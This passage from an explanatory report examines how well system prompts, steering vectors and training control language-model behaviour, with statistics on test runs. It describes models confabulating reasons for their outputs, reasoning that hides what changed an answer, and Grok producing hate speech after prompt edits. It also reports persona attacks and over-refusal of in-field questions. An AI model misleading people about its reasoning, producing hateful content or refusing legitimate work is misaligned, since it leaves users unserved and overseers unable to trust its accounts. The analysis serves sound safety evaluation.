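Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the vector was added at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors didn't make Claude answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement can't explain the result.

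Claude's ability to notice injected concepts depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injected thoughts, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that Claude was aware of the concept. In one odd failure, Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", and Claude denied noticing anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

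In another experiment, Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in Claude's reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had added the vector for "bread" to the activations over the earlier sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the reply had no such effect.

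Claude's claim that it meant to say the word was grounded, because the claim changed when the earlier activations did. But Claude made up the reason it gave, since the real cause was Lindsey's intervention. A model told to act as a cardiologist might likewise be right that it meant to be cautious but wrong about why.

Later research suggests that models can get better at noticing injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which a little extra training raised detection to up to 95.5%, with 71.2% of concepts correctly identified. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the token scores of open models even though their written answers were denials.

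The second paper also cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. They may detect only that something is unusual, which would do little to explain the effect of a role prompt, since a role prompt is ordinary text.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer often leaves out what changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Both models are now several generations old.

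Counting mentions would work less well for roles. A model told to be a cardiologist may write "as a cardiologist" whether or not the role affected its answer. Changing the fact that the model gives as its reason would be more informative. If Claude holds back because Linnea is not a developer, a biography in which Linnea writes software at weekends should make it more willing to write the code. If the disclaimers continued, the stated reason would be incomplete at best.

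## How far prompts can be relied on to control behaviour

A developer can rely on a prompt they cannot explain, as long as it keeps working. System prompts usually set a tone, restrict the assistant to a subject, list requests it should refuse and add safety rules. Providers train models to give these instructions priority over what the user writes.

In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) collected the claims that researchers made between 2022 and 2025 about using prompts to control models' behaviour. They started with 923 records, kept 287 papers, and found disagreement about every goal they examined. Some papers reported that stating values explicitly made unsafe answers less common. Others described models that stopped following instructions in long contexts, drifted over several turns, or behaved differently when the same instructions were reordered. When instructions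 conflicted, models sometimes followed the lower-priority one more reliably.

These findings can all be true because the papers tested different models and rules. The review sorted claims but did not estimate how often a typical system prompt fails.

In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a common instruction, to stay on one subject. They gave five open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) roles in 21 fields, such as medical assistant, and told them to refuse questions outside the field. The models refused between 18% and 66% of ordinary off-topic questions, and between 1% and 45% of those written to trick them into answering. The model with the highest refusal rate on ordinary off-topic questions also refused nearly half of the questions in its own field. Larger commercial models may do much better, but developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their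 system prompts, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026).

### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who mention it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts also goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

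xAI published an explanation three days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The model itself had not changed. xAI switched Grok off on X the following afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

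A copy of the full statement, on a page titled *groks instructies*, lists eleven added instructions. Many are unremarkable, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. To find the cause, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations", which are tests that remove part of a prompt and keep the rest. It blamed three lines:

- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
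- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response".
- The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and told it not to repeat information from the post.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok ignore its core values in some cases to produce an engaging reply, and made it reinforce views that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

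None of the lines mentions Hitler or calls for hatred. An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless in a thread about football but favours an extremist reply in a thread of extremist posts. The effect depended on posts that the instruction's writer had never seen, so reading the line or trying it on ordinary posts might not have revealed the danger. Another added line told Grok to stick strongly to "truth-seeking and neutrality", but it did not prevent the replies.

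xAI published no counts from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. Removing one line at a time would take only eleven tests, but it can mislead when lines work together. Suppose the line about tone produces extremist replies only when the line about causing offence is also present. Removing either one stops the replies, so each looks like the whole cause. If either line is enough by itself, removing one changes nothing and both look innocent. Testing every combination of eleven lines would require 2¹¹, or 2,048, prompts, each with many runs.

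Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The edits collected in *Who Controls the Conversation?* show that xAI deleted this line on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July. If the published line stayed in place during the ablations, the ablations show only that the three older lines mattered in a prompt that contained it.

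### How many clean tests are enough

A developer who wants to find failures before release can run a prompt many times and count them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than this. For large n, it is close to 3/n:

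| Runs, all without failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a prompt produces no failures in 300 test runs, its true failure rate is probably below about 1% and may be zero. But the result is also consistent with a rate close to 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily conversations. The risk also grows with the length of a conversation. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, a conversation with 20 replies has about an 18% chance of containing at least one violation.

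The runs also have to be independent, so 300 repetitions with greedy decoding on a deterministic server count as only one.

All this applies to one wording of a request. Even if the system prompt never changes, users phrase their requests differently, and a rule that holds for one phrasing may fail for another. Suppose the developer picks ten wordings at random from those that users send, and each wording either always works or always fails. If all ten work, the formula with n = 10 gives an upper limit of 26% for the share of wordings that fail.

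Running each of the ten wordings 30 times gives 300 runs but leaves the 26% upper bound unchanged, because the sample still contains only ten wordings. Running 300 different wordings once each is better. If none fails, the failure rate averaged over everything users send is below about 1%, although a small share of wordings could still fail every time.

This holds only if the wordings are a random sample of real use. Ten paraphrases by one language model are not. Hostile users don't choose wordings at random either, because they keep trying until something works. If one wording in a thousand leads the model to break a rule, someone who tries 3,000 random wordings has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

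After a model update, the developer has to restart the count of test runs, because the formula assumes that every run is a draw from the same distribution, and the new version has a different one. The old results are still some evidence, since Zhou and colleagues could partly predict persona effects in one model from those in another. But a rough prediction of average effects can't rule out a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs. The count also restarts when the developer edits the prompt, even to fix a failure found in testing, or when the provider changes its own hidden instructions. A developer with 20 rules to check, at 300 runs each, needs 6,000 new runs after every change.

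Some regulators have started to treat the text of a prompt as evidence about behaviour. *Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann and colleagues, describes a July 2025 US executive order that lets companies selling language models to federal agencies disclose the system prompt to help show that a model is politically neutral. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI has providers give the system prompt to evaluators, which connects the text more closely to testing. But the code doesn't require a log of changes or a new evaluation when the prompt changes.

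The review warns that such rules can create a "false sense of control". It recommends recording each version of a prompt and testing behaviour against thresholds set before release. Testing is useful because the failure rate depends on the prompt, the model and the inputs together, so nobody can work it out from the prompt alone.

### Amplifying the system prompt

When a model follows its system prompt too weakly, developers usually rewrite the prompt. Dong and colleagues instead amplify its effect while the model is writing. At each step, they calculate the scores for the next token twice, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then add a multiple of the difference:

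new score = z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def)

Suppose a model playing a six-year-old is asked at what temperature iron melts, and can reply only with the exact figure or "I don't know". The exact figure scores 3 with the child prompt and 5 with the default prompt, while "I don't know" scores 2 and 1. With the child prompt alone, the model gives the exact figure 73% of the time. With α = 1, the exact figure's score falls to 3 + (3 − 5) = 1 and the score for "I don't know" rises to 2 + (2 − 1) = 3, so the model gives the exact figure only 12% of the time.

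On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as length limits, an α of 1 improved all five models, by 8.5 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 1 to 2.5 points for the others. An α of 2 made four of the five worse than they were without amplification.

The method also made the smallest Qwen model less sensitive to wording. Its accuracy had a spread of 7 points across five versions of the same IFEval instructions. With α = 1, the spread fell to 3.6 points and every version scored higher.

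Keeping an assistant to its subject proved harder. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Setting | Answers questions in its field | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses off-topic questions written to trick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 99% | 18% | 1% |
| α = 1 | 73% | 61% | 15% |
| α = 2 | 44% | 81% | 30% |
| α = 3, compared with an "overly helpful" prompt | 96% | 63% | 5% |

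Dong and colleagues write that acceptance of legitimate questions stays stable or rises as α increases, but it fell in all five models with the default comparison. The last row uses a different comparison, a prompt describing an assistant who answers everything regardless of its role. With that comparison, the model kept nearly all its legitimate answers but still answered about 95% of the trick questions.

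Amplification roughly doubles the computation. It also requires access to the token scores, so a developer can't add it to a commercial model that returns only text. And it strengthens all of the prompt's effects, including unintended ones. Amplifying Grok's added instructions might have strengthened the tendencies that xAI was trying to remove.

### Steering and prompting on the same test

Prompts have performed well against steering with vectors, even though steering looks like a more direct way to control a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, finetuning and several kinds of steering in *AxBench*, using two Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters. Each method had to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests.

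A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for responding to the request and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low whenever one of them is low. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, while a fluent answer that includes the concept but ignores the request gets zero. The researchers chose the strength of each intervention on half of the requests and tested the intervention on the other half. Prompting scored highest, followed by finetuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

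Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, when the researchers used labelled examples to select the features. Finetuning had itself come behind prompting, so this result does not put sparse autoencoders ahead of prompts. The trained replacement by Heyman and Vandeputte, which varies its strength from token to token, compared favourably with prompting on AxBench but came behind it on the more complex instructions of IFEval. Training the replacement also requires answers that the model wrote under a successful prompt, so someone has to find that prompt first.

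*One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026) still described prompting as a strong baseline that can offer a better balance between control and text quality.

Steering vectors are also sensitive to how they are made. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention the same and changed only the text and token positions that supplied the activations for the vector. This substantially changed how often steering worked, across three models and four families of tasks. The most effective vectors came from the point where the model was about to produce the behaviour. A developer who replaces a prompt with a vector therefore still has to make a choice whose effect is hard to predict, and needs as many clean runs as with a prompt to bound the failure rate.

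AxBench tests whether a method can add content to an answer, but many safety rules are meant to keep content out, often against a user's wishes. Prompts could do worse on a test of keeping content out, because users can argue against an instruction. Steering has not solved this problem either, since models with Lu and colleagues' cap on the Assistant Axis still gave more than 40% of the harmful answers they had given under hostile roles.

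### Changing the weights

Training can make a model less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured where the sensitivity comes from. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example. Wordings that helped on some questions hurt on others, so searching for a single best prompt can't remove that part of the variability.

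Training on several wordings at once, an apparent remedy, can produce conflicting changes to a model's parameters. The training procedure calculates a gradient for each wording, which indicates how to change every parameter to improve the answer, and then averages the gradients. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs, and that averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' total size.

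Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's two solutions, drops the smallest changes, finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +4, +2 and −3 to a parameter, the ordinary average is +1, while Prompt-TIES averages only +4 and +2, which gives +3.

When training could change all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on many paraphrases raised accuracy more but did not reliably reduce this variance.

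Lower variance doesn't guarantee better answers. If a model answers a question correctly in half of all wordings, the variance in correctness is 0.25. Halving this to 0.125 could mean that the model answers correctly in about 85% of wordings, or in about 15%. Because some variance remains, a developer still has to test many wordings.

Training can also be used more narrowly, to remove an unwanted persona. Li and colleagues' method, PACE, starts with a persona vector, such as one for sycophancy. It then trains the model so that a prompt asking for sycophancy no longer moves the activations in the sycophantic direction before the answer begins. The training also keeps the rest of the activation close to what a prompt asking for honesty produces, so that the model still gives a sensible answer.

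A judge scored how completely the persona had disappeared, from 0 to 100, on 50 questions with five new wordings of the instruction. Li and colleagues also had another language model attack the edited model by rewriting each request five times, and counted only the attempt that brought out the most of the persona. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Persona | Before training | After training | After training, under attack |
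|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100 | 99 |

PACE did more in this test than any prompt could, because the prompts called for the persona. But two of the personas partly returned under attack, and the model's average on four general benchmarks fell by three to five points. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the sycophancy score reached only 77.9 even without an attack.

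Even with perfect scores on five wordings, up to 45% of all wordings could still bring out the persona, assuming the five were a random sample. The attacks found some such wordings for sycophancy, but for impoliteness, the attacks and tests in four other languages are further evidence that few exist.

### Where a prompt is enough

Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what happens to an answer that breaks the rule. If someone asks a model for feedback as an experienced editor and reads the result, a bad answer means losing a minute and trying again. An expert role may be worth using here because Ji and colleagues found that it led to deeper answers in most models, although roles also made those models break more formatting rules. The same applies to setting a tone, writing first drafts and brainstorming, as long as someone reads the text before it is used.

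When a program uses a model's reply, it can check the format and ask again if the format is wrong. If 20% of replies fail this check and failures are independent, only 0.8% of requests will still lack a valid reply after three attempts. Failures often aren't independent, because an awkward request may fail every time. The program then has no valid reply, but this is usually safer than passing on a malformed one.

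Other rules need a guarantee that no prompt can provide. A shop might tell its assistant never to refund more than €100 without approval. After 300 tests without a violation, the assistant could still break this rule in up to 1% of similar conversations, and a determined customer may find a wording that works more often. If the payment system rejects larger refunds that lack approval, the limit holds for every wording and every version of the model. Similarly, an assistant with read-only access to a database can't delete records, whatever its prompt. These checks can have bugs too, but a programmer can inspect their code line by line.

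Such a check is possible only when someone can state the rule precisely enough for a program. A program can check an amount of money, but it cannot fully check for dangerous medical advice or hate speech. For these, a developer can have a person approve each answer or use a second model as a reviewer. If the first model breaks the rule in 1% of its answers and the reviewer misses 10% of violations, one answer in a thousand will break the rule and get through, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. They may not be, because a request that misleads one model can mislead another. The developer therefore has to test the two models together, on the kinds of request that cause the first one to fail.
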